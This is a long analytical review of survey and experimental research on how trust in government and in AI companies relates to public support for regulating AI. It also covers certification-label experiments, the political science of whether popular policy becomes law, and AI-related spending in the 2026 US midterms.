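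### Trust in government or belief in its power?

The main result for government, +0.23, comes from the three-question scale, which mixes trust with belief in governments' power to regulate AI. The scale's correlation with support for a slowdown is practically zero (−0.05), while the single trust question's is −0.28. The published standard deviations make it possible to separate the trust question from the two questions about power, because covariance is a correlation multiplied by both standard deviations, and covariances add up. The sum of the three answers has a covariance with support for a slowdown of 3 × 1.56 × 1.56 × −0.05 ≈ −0.37. The trust question contributes 1.77 × 1.56 × −0.28 ≈ −0.77, so the two questions about power must contribute about +0.40. The sum of those two answers has a standard deviation of about 3.8, so its correlation with support for a slowdown is 0.40 ÷ (3.8 × 1.56)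 ≈ +0.07.

People who trust governments are less likely than others to want a slowdown, while people who believe governments are able to regulate AI are, if anything, slightly more likely to. When the hand calculation includes the two as separate predictors, alongside trust in companies and in AI systems, the coefficient is about +0.20 for belief in governments' ability and about +0.06 for trust in governments, which is too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size. These are approximations from rounded figures and leave out demographics, but the difference between the two is large. Most of the +0.23 seems to come from the belief that governments are able to regulate AI.

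Bullock and colleagues warn against reading their scale as trust in government more broadly, but in their abstract they refer to people with "higher trust in government", which will mislead readers who stop there. The result supports a narrower version of the trusted-enforcer theory, in which people want rules when they think someone can enforce them. Wishful thinking could produce the same pattern if people who already want a slowdown persuade themselves that governments could bring it about.

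### A weaker link in seven countries

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Most of their study is an experiment on how people want AI regulated, but they also asked how strongly respondents agreed, on a scale from 1 to 7, that "AI requires regulation". The overall average was 5.28, and country averages ranged from 4.77 in India to 5.59 in China.

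The regression compares people within the same country, grouping them by low, neutral or high trust and by low, neutral or high perceived risk. The table shows how much more strongly one group agreed than another when their other characteristics were equal.

| Comparison | Difference in points | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High or low trust in government | +0.12 | −0.03 to +0.28 |
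| High or low trust in technology firms | +0.13 | −0.02 to +0.29 |
| High or low perceived risk | +0.63 | +0.49 to +0.78 |
| High or low knowledge of AI | +0.26 | +0.16 to +0.35 |
| High or low education | +0.66 | +0.52 to +0.80 |
| Aged 65 and over or 18 to 34 | +0.60 | +0.45 to +0.76 |

The confidence intervals for both trust coefficients include zero. In Lundgren and Tallberg's regression table, a star marks the coefficient for trust in technology firms as significant at the 5% level, but a coefficient of 0.133 with a standard error of 0.080 is not significant at that level. Lundgren and Tallberg correctly report no significant link in their text.

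They also ran a second model to predict whether people chose 5 or more on the scale. In it, people with high trust in technology firms had 30% higher odds of agreeing that AI requires regulation than people with low trust (confidence interval 4% to 63%). The distrusted-business theory predicts the opposite. Because only one of the two models gave a significant result, this is weak evidence that trusting technology firms makes people want regulation, but it does count against a strong effect in the other direction. Trust in government was not clearly linked to support for regulation in the second model either.

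Perceived risk also predicts support for regulation, though the pattern is odd. People who placed AI midway between an opportunity and a risk agreed 0.21 points less that it requires regulation than people who saw it as an opportunity. This is probably because people who choose the middle of one scale tend to choose the middle of the next, as there is no obvious reason for indifference to lower support for regulation.

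Inattention may have affected the result for knowledge as well. To count as knowledgeable, a respondent had to recognise facial recognition as a use of AI, Anthropic as an AI company, and deepfakes as a feared consequence. About 23% got all three right. A respondent who wasn't paying attention would probably fail this quiz and also give lukewarm answers about regulation. Roughly 39% of the sample failed a separate attention check, though it was a demanding one.

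The survey is less precise than its size suggests. Because it reached too few people with little education, its weights count some respondents in India, South Africa and the United Kingdom as 16 or 17 people each. By the usual formula, weights this uneven reduce the effective sample from 14,239 to about 4,400. The survey could easily have missed a small effect of trust.

### Why the two surveys differ

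The two surveys largely agree on trust in government. Lundgren and Tallberg's high-trust group is plausibly about two standard deviations more trusting than their low-trust group, given the seven-point scale. If so, their estimate of +0.12 points corresponds to a standardised coefficient of about +0.04, with an interval from about −0.01 to +0.09. Bullock and colleagues' single question has a coefficient of +0.08 in the full model, which is within that interval. Only Bullock and colleagues' result is statistically significant, but both could be estimates of the same small effect.

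The choice of controls accounts for most of the remaining difference. Lundgren and Tallberg controlled for perceived risk but not for trust in AI systems. Repeating the hand calculation with their variables (trust in governments, trust in companies and perceived risk) gives a coefficient of about +0.04 for trust in governments. With only the two kinds of institutional trust, the coefficient is zero. The positive coefficient in the American data therefore depends heavily on controlling for trust in AI systems.

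Whether a study should control for trust in chatbots depends on where that trust comes from. If people trust chatbots because they trust the government to keep chatbots safe, controlling for it removes one way that trust in government lowers support for a slowdown. The total effect of trust in government then looks more positive than it is. If people trust chatbots because they have used them, controlling for that trust is correct.

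The American and seven-country results do disagree about trust in companies. The coefficient in the American survey is −0.14 in the full model and about −0.23 in the hand calculation that leaves out trust in AI systems. The seven-country result corresponds to about +0.04. Different controls can't explain the gap, because matching them widens it.

The most likely explanation is the difference in the outcomes measured. Someone who trusts OpenAI can easily agree that AI "requires regulation" while picturing rules that OpenAI would accept, but will find it harder to support a campaign to slow the company down. The results for perceived risk fit this explanation, because it predicts answers less strongly when the question is vague. Its standardised coefficient is about 0.2 for agreeing that AI requires regulation and 0.49 for supporting a slowdown.

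The surveys also differed in the kind of trust they measured. Lundgren and Tallberg asked about confidence in technology companies, which include makers of phones and search engines. Bullock and colleagues asked whether the creators of language models put safety over profits, and someone who answers "no" has more or less given a reason for restraining them.

The seven-country regression allows average support to differ between countries but estimates a single effect of trust for all of them. If trust in government raises support for regulation in Germany and lowers it in India, the two effects would partly cancel out. In China, answers varied much less than elsewhere (a standard deviation of 1.00, against 1.97 in India), which leaves little variation for trust to explain, and Chinese respondents may hesitate to admit distrust. A separate regression for the 2,012 Americans would be the fairest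 comparison with the 2023 survey.

The effect of the change of year is harder to assess. In 2023, Democrats trusted the American government more than Republicans did. By December 2025 this had reversed, but Democrats still supported regulating AI more. That could weaken or reverse a positive link between trust and support for regulation within the United States. But Americans make up only 14% of the seven-country sample, so the change of president can't have moved the combined result much.

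Agreement near the top of the scale does little to explain the lack of a link with trust in government. If almost everyone had chosen 6 or 7, there would have been little variation for trust to predict, but the answers are spread slightly more widely than the slowdown scores, with a standard deviation of 1.63 compared with 1.56. The model of who chose 5 or more, which ignores differences at the top, also showed no link with trust in government.

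### Binding rules, voluntary measures and support for AI itself

In the German study *Sustainability challenges of artificial intelligence and Citizens' regulatory preferences*, König, Wurster and Siewert (2023) asked a representative sample about rules for AI's transparency and energy use. They distinguished two things that a question about "regulation" combines: hard regulation, which is binding, and soft regulation, which relies on information, incentives and voluntary commitments.

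People with less trust in technology companies were less willing to rely on soft regulation (voluntary promises), but no more likely to demand hard regulation (laws). König and colleagues point out that hard regulation still becomes more attractive by comparison, because soft regulation loses support. The finding may help explain why, in one of the seven-country models, greater trust in technology firms is associated with slightly more agreement that AI requires regulation. Some of those who agree may have soft regulation in mind.

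People who thought policymakers competent were more supportive of soft regulation. König and colleagues had predicted that people who doubt policymakers' competence would prefer soft measures, since these leave more to the market. Perhaps people think even a voluntary scheme is worthwhile only if someone capable designs it. Party politics had little to do with opinions about either kind of regulation, but caring about the long-term future was strongly linked to support for both.

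Zhang and Dafoe used their 2018 survey to test whether trust predicts support for *developing* AI. On a scale from −2 to +2, the coefficients for trust to manage AI were −0.03 for companies and +0.02 for the US government. These and the coefficients for other bodies could all be due to chance. The results for trust in similar bodies to develop AI were similar. Zhang and Dafoe contrast this with research on genetically modified food and nanotechnology, where people who trust the industry and its regulators tend to be more accepting of the technology.

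Their null result has limited bearing on regulation. The analysis was exploratory, meaning they had not planned it before seeing the data. It also used trust in universities and non-profit organisations as the reference category. If the coefficients measure differences from that category, as the term normally implies, they show only that trust in companies predicts support for AI no better than trust in universities and non-profits does. Both might still predict it. Most importantly, people can support the development of AI and still want it regulated. In the same survey, 82% of Americans agreed that AI or robots need careful management.

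A 2021 survey of 3,524 American adults provides evidence that support for using AI and support for governing it have different sources. In *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2022) asked separately whether AI should be used, whether it should be "carefully managed" and whether it should be "regulated by the government". They analysed the answers with a structural equation model, a set of linked regressions that can include attitudes each measured by several questions. People who expected AI to benefit them or society were more in favour of using it, but expected benefits did not explain their views on governing it.

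O'Shaughnessy and colleagues did not measure trust in institutions. The closest measure in their model is techno-scepticism, which was among the important predictors of attitudes to AI. One of its four questions is whether new technologies are more about making profits than improving people's lives, which is close to distrust of companies. The other three are about worry and discomfort with technology, so the scale can't separate concern about companies from concern about their products. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also caution that models with a different causal order could fit the same data equally well.

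A group of 425 students finishing a graduate course in AI, most of whom worked in technical jobs, answered the same questions as the public. The students supported careful management of AI more strongly than the public did, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, but did not support government regulation any more strongly. Wanting somebody to manage AI and wanting the government to do it are evidently separate opinions, and trust in government is more likely to affect the second.

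In Singapore, trust in government seems to encourage people to use autonomous systems. The Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2025) describes a 2024 study by two of its researchers, Pande and Taeihagh, in which people who trusted the government more tended to be more willing to use these systems, and perceived risk was a major deterrent. The game theorists' models likewise assume that users adopt AI when they trust whoever oversees it. But the study concerns adoption, in a country with unusually high trust in government, and doesn't show whether those users want more rules or fewer.

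If perceived risk is the best predictor of support for restraint, trust may matter mainly because it affects how much risk people perceive. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, experience, and innovation*, studied concern about AI in a large survey of American adults. People's level of concern was linked to their general trust in science, their experience of using a language model, and a preference for precaution over unrestricted innovation. Trust in scientists could therefore affect support for regulation even if trust in politicians does not, but no regression described here includes both trust in science and support for regulating AI.

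The table brings the results together. Coefficients are standardised unless it gives them in points, so their sizes are not comparable across all rows.

| Study | Outcome | Predictor | Sign and size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bullock and colleagues | Slowdown of AI | Trust in government, three questions | +0.23, or +0.16 with perceived risk equal |
| | | Trust in government, one question | +0.09, or +0.08 with perceived risk equal |
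| | | Trust in AI companies | −0.27, or −0.14 with perceived risk equal |
| | | Perceived risk | +0.49 |
| | Bans on advanced AI | Trust in AI companies | −0.11, or no clear link with perceived risk equal |
| | | Perceived risk | +0.59 |
| Lundgren and Tallberg | AI requires regulation | Trust in government | +0.12 points, high or low; could be chance |
| | | Trust in technology firms | +0.13 points, high or low; could be chance |
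| | | Perceived risk | +0.63 points, high or low |
| König and colleagues | Soft regulation | Policymakers' perceived competence | Positive |
| | | Trust in technology companies | Positive |
| | Hard regulation | Trust in technology companies | No clear link |
| Zhang and Dafoe | Developing AI | Trust in the US government to manage AI | +0.02 points; could be chance |
| | | Trust in companies to manage AI | −0.03 points; could be chance |
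| O'Shaughnessy and colleagues | Governing AI | Expected benefits of AI | No clear link |
| Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy | Using autonomous systems | Trust in government | Positive |

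## Experiments on who should regulate AI

Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country survey found no clear link between trust and agreeing that AI requires regulation. It also included an experiment on what kind of regulation people want. Respondents cared far more about the purpose of the rules than about who writes them. On average, they slightly preferred that government authorities write the rules rather than technology firms, and this preference seems to have been stronger among people who trust their government.

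### A sample choice

In a conjoint experiment, people choose between proposals whose features vary at random. A respondent might see these two proposals and have to say which she prefers for regulating AI in the workplace:

| | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The purpose is to strengthen | people's safety against AI harms | technological innovation in AI |
| The rules come from | government authorities | technology firms |
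| The rules apply at the | national level | international level |

A respondent may pick Proposal 1 because it is about safety, because it comes from the government or because it is national, and researchers cannot tell which from one choice. But each respondent made nine choices, three each about AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, and the software combined the features at random every time. Over 128,151 choices, safety proposals were therefore as likely as innovation proposals to come from the government and to apply nationally. If people chose safety proposals more often, it must have been because of their purpose.

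### Purpose matters more than who writes the rules

A proposal was 12.5 percentage points more likely to win if its purpose was safety rather than innovation. Government authorities had a 2.9-point advantage over technology firms, as did international rules over national ones.

These figures understate people's preferences because the two proposals often shared a feature. The software ruled out identical pairs, but in three out of seven pairs both proposals still had the same purpose, so purpose could not affect the choice. Dividing the 12.5-point gap by 4/7 gives a gap of about 22 points in the pairs where the purposes differed, which means that about 61% of people chose safety and 39% chose innovation. The same calculation gives about 52.5% for government authorities and 47.5% for technology firms.

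A proposal's position on the screen had a bigger effect than that. Respondents picked the first proposal 55.8% of the time, whatever it contained, which suggests many people had no strong view about who should write the rules. The order effect does not bias the results, because every feature appeared equally often in both positions.

The preference for government also grew during the survey. Each respondent saw three subjects, and the preference was 4.0 points stronger for the second and 2.9 points stronger for the third than for the first. Since the average was 2.9 points, the advantage in the first subject must have been only about 0.6 points (2.9 − (4.0 + 2.9) ÷ 3), which could easily be chance. The subjects came in random order, so differences between them cannot explain the change. Respondents may have noticed this feature only after a few choices, or thinking about several uses of AI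 may have made them more reluctant to leave the rules to firms. A voter first hearing about a bill is probably more like a respondent at the start of the survey. The preference for safety, by contrast, did not clearly change.

Respondents also rated each proposal from 1 to 7. The least popular combination (innovation, technology firms, national) scored about 4.46 and the most popular (safety, government, international) about 4.81. Both are above the midpoint of 4, so people mildly supported every kind of regulation proposed, including self-regulation.

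The government's advantage was 4.6 points for policing and 3.4 for warfare. For the workplace it was 0.6, which could be chance. The government is itself a main user of AI in policing and warfare, so respondents may have wanted to keep firms out of public decisions more than they wanted officials to inspect AI companies. None of the proposals concerned the development of advanced AI, and they specified who would write the rules but not who would enforce them.

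### Differences between countries

The table shows each preference in percentage points. A minus sign means that people preferred the opposite.

| | Safety over innovation | Government over technology firms | International over national |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United Kingdom | +22.2 | +5.2 | +3.4 |
| Germany | +21.0 | +5.7 | +4.2 |
| United States | +16.8 | +2.8 | +0.4 (could be chance) |
| South Africa | +14.2 | −3.0 (could be chance) | +7.0 |
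| Brazil | +9.3 | −2.6 | +4.6 |
| India | +3.0 (could be chance) | +1.6 (could be chance) | +5.4 |
| China | +1.3 (could be chance) | +10.5 | −4.0 |

People in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred government authorities, and Brazilians slightly preferred technology firms. Indians and South Africans had no clear preference, though Indians' preference for government is statistically significant without the survey's very uneven weights.

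Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people turn to private bodies where the state is less able to govern complex technology. Brazil fits this explanation because it was near the bottom of Pew's ranking of how much people trust their own country to regulate AI. But the United States ranked only slightly higher, and Americans preferred the government. Brazilians and South Africans also preferred firms only for the workplace, where many people may think that employers know best.

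In the American results, the choice of regulator mattered much less than the purpose. When the effects are added up, a national proposal from the government to promote innovation would win about 43% of the time, while one from technology firms to protect safety would win about 57% of the time. Lundgren and Tallberg argue that the US emphasis on innovation and self-regulation is out of step with what Americans want. Their experiment supports this strongly for innovation but only weakly for self-regulation.

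### Elites and everyone else

The 1,632 "elite" respondents had high education, a high income and a professional or managerial job. Their preference for safety was 8.5 points weaker than that of the 6,446 respondents who had none of these, and their preference for government was 8.6 points stronger.

If the remaining respondents were about halfway between the two groups, people outside the elite would have had almost no preference between government and technology firms. Officials and campaigners, who mostly have high-status jobs, could then easily overestimate how much the public cares whether the government writes the rules.

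Some of the gap may come from differences between countries, because the comparison pools respondents from all seven. About 48% of Indian and 35% of Chinese respondents had high incomes, compared with 13% or 14% in Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. The elite group therefore probably includes many people from India and China. Those two countries had the weakest preference for safety, and China had the strongest preference for government.

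### Does trust affect who people want to regulate AI?

The researchers split respondents at the median of their confidence in their own government, and separately at the median of their confidence in technology companies. Respondents with more confidence in their government had a stronger preference for government authorities over firms. The preference was weaker among those with more confidence in technology companies, but they still slightly favored government authorities.

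This fits common sense, partly because when people choose between the government and technology firms, they are close to saying which they trust more. The true pattern may be stronger than these comparisons suggest, because people who trust one also tend to trust the other (a correlation of 0.44), but the two kinds of trust push them toward opposite choices.

The evidence is still weak. Lundgren and Tallberg registered most of their hypotheses before collecting the data, which prevents researchers from searching for patterns and reporting whichever they find. They did not register the comparisons by trust, which they label exploratory. They looked at four traits (knowledge of AI and trust in the government, the United Nations and technology companies) and three features of the proposals. If none of the 12 possible links were real and the tests were independent, there would still be a 46%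 chance that at least one looked significant at the 5% level (1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 0.46). They show the results for trust only in charts, without a test of whether the two halves differ.

Respondents also answered the questions about trust after making all nine choices, so someone who had just picked the government several times might report more confidence in it to be consistent. Differences between countries could also create the pattern. Chinese respondents usually report very high trust in their government, so they probably make up a large share of the high-trust half. That half would then prefer government authorities more strongly even if trust made no difference within any country. Repeating the comparison within each country would test this explanation.

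Even a registered comparison could not show that trust changes people's preferences, because the researchers randomised the proposals and not the respondents' trust. For example, someone may trust the government because she has always favoured a strong state.

The comparisons and the regression on the same respondents suggest that trust is more closely related to people's choice of regulator than to whether they want AI regulated. RAND's American respondents likewise agreed much more about the need for oversight than about which institution they trusted. If this is right, a fall in trust in the US government would make a government regulator less popular without reducing support for regulation.

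### News and arguments about AI

Heinrich and Witko (2025), in *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, randomly assigned people to read about how technology would affect either routine, repetitive jobs or white-collar work, then asked them about regulating AI. A placebo group read about neither. The researchers expected the information to raise support for regulation, especially among people whose own type of job was affected. It had only a modest effect on average, but people who knew more about technology responded strongly.

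One explanation is that people need some knowledge of technology to see how an article about automation relates to a law. But this knowledge was not randomly assigned, and people who have it may also differ in education or in how carefully they read.

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) showed 2,142 Americans messages that presented AI's effect on the environment as positive or negative. The positive messages made people more optimistic about that effect, less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies for adopting AI. This agrees with the surveys in which perceived risk predicts support for restraint, and the experiment is better evidence of cause and effect than the surveys are.

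However, people can come to like AI more and still want the government to deal with its consequences. In an experiment by Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) with 1,041 working-age British adults, those who used generative AI became more positive about it, felt no more at risk from it, and became more supportive of progressive social policy. The experiment did not measure support for AI regulation.

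Most Americans seem to support regulating AI even after hearing arguments against it. The University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that Americans were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation. Majorities in both parties still favoured all five of the survey's domestic proposals, which Congress was considering. The survey was not a randomised experiment, so it cannot show how much the argument reduced support.

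### Parties and companies as messengers

Support for an AI bill can depend on who proposes it. In Verasight's randomised test, naming Senator Bernie Sanders as the sponsor of a bill on public ownership of AI companies lowered Republican support by 11 points. That bill was unusually radical, and the effect might be smaller for a measure such as mandatory safety testing.

An experiment on chatbots suggests that suspicion of political bias makes people less open to a source's arguments. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT, over three rounds, about an economic misconception they held. Some first read a short message indicating that the chatbot was biased against their party. The message made the chatbot 28% less persuasive, and people who had read it argued back more. A regulator that party leaders call biased might have similar trouble convincing people that a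 model is safe or dangerous.

There is little direct evidence on how endorsements by AI companies affect public support for a rule. An endorsement could reassure people that the rule is workable, or it could make them suspicious, since many Americans already think the rules these companies propose are designed to benefit the companies. A researcher could test this by describing the same bill to all participants and telling a random half that OpenAI supports it.

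### Does certification raise trust?

People often trust an AI system more when they learn that somebody has certified it. *Beyond Black Boxes* (De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) asked people to imagine applying for a job at a company that uses a fictional AI system to decide whom to interview. A randomly chosen group also saw a certification label for trustworthy AI, with an explanation of what it meant. The detailed version of the label listed a European Commission expert group's seven requirements for trustworthy AI.

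The table gives the increase over people who saw no label, on seven-point scales.

| Sample | Label | Trust in the system's competence | Trust in its good intentions and integrity | Intention to use it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 128 people, mostly in Germany | Simple | +0.95 | +0.84 | +1.10 |
| 232 people, mostly in Germany | Simple | +2.06 | +1.53 | +2.21 |
| | Detailed | +2.63 | +1.97 | +2.46 |
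| 846 people, mostly in the UK | Detailed | +0.79 | +0.94 | +0.64 |

The researchers recruited the two smaller samples through social media and direct messages. For the third, they used quotas to match the British population by age, gender and ethnicity. The detailed label raised trust in the system's competence by 0.79 in the British sample, compared with 2.63 in the earlier one. The British figure is a better guide to the label's effect on the public because that sample was matched to the population.

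Even 0.79 may be too high an estimate of the label's effect. In the British experiment, people in the comparison group read that their system had not received a certification label, so some of the difference may come from lower trust in a system that seemed to have failed a test. People in the labelled group read that experts had checked the system against criteria for trustworthiness just before saying how trustworthy they thought it was, whereas in everyday life they might not notice the label.

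The British experiment included systems that recommend music or television series as well as systems that judge job and university applications. The label worked about equally well for both. It also reduced trust in uncertified systems. People who had seen a certified system rated the competence of a second, uncertified one 0.30 points lower than did people who had seen no label. If certification is accurate, this effect steers users away from worse systems. If certification is slow or expensive, the effect may also steer them away from good systems made by small companies that are still waiting for a label.

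Other studies have found weaker effects. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which trust seals generally did not change people's trust in AI systems, but did raise it among people who trusted the institution that issued the seal. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) reviews some studies that found labels have no effect and others that found seals on online shops increase trust.

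The result about issuers from Wischnewski and colleagues suggests that if a federal agency certified AI models, people who distrust the government might not find its certificate reassuring. An independent body might do better, since independent experts are more popular than government bodies in American polls. However, the study did not assign trust in the issuer at random, so people who trusted the issuer may have been more trusting in general.

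Certification can also reduce trust when a system works badly. OwnYourAI, a company that sells AI services, summarises an experiment in which unreliable AI lost more trust if it was certified, because people had expected more of it. A regulator that certified a model shortly before a serious accident might lose trust in the same way.

Warnings seem to change trust less than certificates do. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), people discussed a real dilemma from their lives with a chatbot that tended to flatter and agree with them. Some saw a label that disclosed either this tendency or its possible effects. The two labels lowered moral trust in the chatbot by 0.18 and 0.16 standard deviations. With a difference of 0.18, a random person who saw no label would trust the chatbot more than a random person who saw one about 55% of the time, compared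 with 50% if the label had no effect. The warnings had little effect on how far people followed the chatbot's advice.

By the same measure, certification raised trust in the fictional system's competence by about 0.65 standard deviations in the British sample. The two kinds of label contain different information, but experience may also explain part of the gap. People who have just had a helpful conversation with a chatbot can judge it by that conversation as well as the label, while people who read about an imaginary system have only the label. The warning experiment also comes closest of these studies to testing the effect of bad news about AI, but it concerned a known flaw in one chatbot. News of a serious accident might have a much larger effect on trust in AI companies and on support for regulation.

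### The difficulty of randomising trust

Respondents in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment chose between hypothetical proposals, so their choices had no consequences for them, and no party or company was campaigning against the proposals. De Almeida and colleagues measured trust right after people saw the label, so they could not tell whether the effect would last a week. News stories also usually reach people alongside competing stories, which could weaken or cancel their effects.

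The bigger problem for the theories of trust is that researchers rarely assign trust itself at random. They cannot tell people to trust the government, but they can give a random half of a sample a reason to. For example, that half might read an article about an agency that fined an AI company for hiding a failed safety test. If the article raises trust in the agency by 0.5 points and support for regulation by 0.1 points, each extra point of trust would seem to raise support by 0.2 points (0.1 ÷ 0.5).

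That calculation is valid only if the article affects support only through trust in the agency. But readers also learn that an AI company hid a failed safety test, which gives them a reason to want more regulation even if they think no better of the agency. A fairer design would tell everyone about the hidden test and vary only the agency's response, with half reading that it fined the company and half that it took no action. The company's misconduct then couldn't explain a difference in support between the two groups, though people who read about the fine might still conclude that the existing rules are enough.

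## Whether public support for regulation becomes law

Congress has passed no general law on AI safety, although about two thirds or more of Americans have wanted more regulation throughout 2026. California and New York have passed such laws, and dozens of local votes have gone against data centres. Research on earlier issues suggests that a popular policy is most likely to become law when voters care about it a lot, no powerful group opposes it and both parties support it. AI regulation does not fully meet any of these conditions.

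### When policy follows opinion

*Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (Page and Shapiro, 1983) identified 357 significant changes in American opinion on policy between 1935 and 1979. Where policy changed too, it moved in the same direction as opinion about two thirds of the time. *The Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy* (Burstein, 2003) reviewed 30 studies and concluded that opinion usually affects policy, and affects it more when voters consider the issue important compared with others.

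How much voters care about an issue matters because legislators worry about losing votes. Suppose 70% of a district wants AI companies to test their models, but only 2% would change their vote over it. A legislator who opposes testing risks at most 2% of the vote, and advertising funded by a donor who also opposes testing might win back more than that.

In *Testing Theories of American Politics*, Gilens and Page (2014) make the best-known argument that the public has little influence on policy. They studied 1,779 proposed policy changes between 1981 and 2002. After controlling for the preferences of affluent people and interest groups, they found that average citizens' preferences made almost no difference to whether a change happened. Even changes with 80% support happened only about 43% of the time.

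Critics point out that average and affluent Americans usually want the same things, which makes it hard to separate their influence with a regression. The same problem arises with trust in governments and trust in AI companies, which also overlap. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found that middle-income and affluent people agreed on 1,594 of the 1,779 proposals. On the other 185, affluent people got their way 53% of the time and middle-income people 47%. Omar Bashir's *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (2015) used simulated data to show that the method can miss real influence by average citizens. These criticisms weaken the claim that only the rich influence policy, but they don't change the 43% adoption rate for popular changes. Such changes often fail because the American system makes it easier to block a law than to pass one.

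*The Democratic Deficit in the States* (Lax and Phillips, 2012) compared public opinion and policy on 39 questions in all 50 states. Policy matched majority opinion only about half the time, and matched it more often on salient issues.

Business has most influence when few voters are paying attention. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, Culpepper (2010) studied corporate takeover rules in several rich countries and found that managers usually got the rules they wanted until the issue drew wide public attention. For *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) followed 98 issues in Washington and found only a weak link between a side's resources and its success. The side defending existing policy had the greater advantage, and existing federal policy on AI is light regulation.

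Agreement between the parties also matters. *The Limits of Party* (Curry and Lee, 2020) shows that most laws still pass Congress with substantial support from both parties. Agreement among voters is not enough to pass a law. About nine in ten Americans supported background checks for more gun buyers in 2013, but a bill to require them got 54 of the 60 Senate votes it needed. The bill's opponents were well organised and more likely than its supporters to base their vote on the issue.

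### Neither party has a clear lead on AI

Republican and Democratic voters agree on much of what the government should do about AI. The Associated Press' *64% of Americans say AI is developing too fast, AP-NORC poll finds* (2026) reports an October survey by the news agency and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. Sixty-four percent of adults said AI is developing too fast, 27% said the pace is about right and 8% said it is too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. About half said this about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China.

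The parties differ more on speed. About three quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans said that AI is developing too fast.

In the same poll, 67% of adults disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI. Their disapproval may have little to do with AI in particular, because another AP-NORC survey that autumn found that 64% disapproved of his performance overall.

Disapproval of the president had not led to confidence in the Democrats on AI. Few people in the AP-NORC poll thought either party had an advantage on the issue. In July, Pew Research Center found that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. Republicans even had a small lead in a September New York Times/Siena poll (Rothschild, 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*). A voter who wants AI regulated but sees no difference between the parties on AI has no reason to choose between them on that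 issue.

Data centres may be different. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reports a 21-point Democratic advantage on the issue among voters in battleground races. The figure comes from a poll publicised by Climate Power, an advocacy group with an interest in showing that opposition to data centres wins votes.

### How much voters care about AI

Estimates of how many voters care about AI range from 1% to more than half, mostly because pollsters ask different questions.

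| Poll, autumn 2026 | What people said | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cygnal, after the election | AI was what drove their vote | 1% |
| NBC News, October | AI data centres are the country's most important issue | 3% |
| Gallup, October | Data-centre construction is extremely important to their vote for Congress | 30% |
| AP-NORC, October | AI is among the most important issues in their vote | 35% |
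| Exit polls, November | AI data centres were a major or crucial factor in their vote | Over 50% |

The low figures come from questions that make people choose one issue, and the high figures from questions that let them call several important. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports AP-NORC results in which 85% named the economy, 84% the cost of living, 69% health care and 64% the war with Iran, but only 35% named AI. On average, people named more than three of these five issues.

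In July, the Pew Research Center (2026) asked registered voters to name, without a list to choose from, the one issue they most wanted candidates for Congress to discuss. Fewer than 4% named AI, while economic issues accounted for 29% of the answers.

Senior congressional aides did not expect AI to matter much to voters either. In an April survey, 6% thought AI or data centres would be among voters' three most important issues, while 93% named the cost of living (Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026)). Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2019) found in *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* that senior aides often misjudged what their constituents wanted, and that those who relied more on business groups were less accurate. But the aides surveyed in April rated AI's importance to voters close to how voters themselves rated it when they had to choose.

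Many people want strict rules for AI companies even though the issue does not decide their vote. Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, asked voters which industries the Democrats should crack down on after the election. Its founder told a webinar that AI companies and data centres ranked alongside health insurers and drug companies (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

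### Money in the 2026 midterms

The November 2026 midterm elections were the first in which AI companies and investors spent heavily to influence Congress. They spent through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums but cannot coordinate their spending with candidates. These committees spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

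Most of the money came from two networks, Leading the Future and Public First, which each supported candidates from both parties. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules to replace state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

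The largest fight between Leading the Future and Public First was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act on AI safety. When he ran in the Democratic primary for a House seat in June, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

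The candidate Leading the Future opposed lost, but the winner also supported AI safety. Public First spent almost twice as much as Leading the Future and still lost, so spending alone does not explain the result. The primary was also a poor test of whether voters wanted regulation, because the top two candidates both ran on it. Its main effect may be on other legislators, who now know that writing an AI law can attract $8 million in hostile advertising.

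In the general election, Leading the Future spent more on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, than on any other candidate in a competitive race. Two of its committees spent $4.8 million on her campaign. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".

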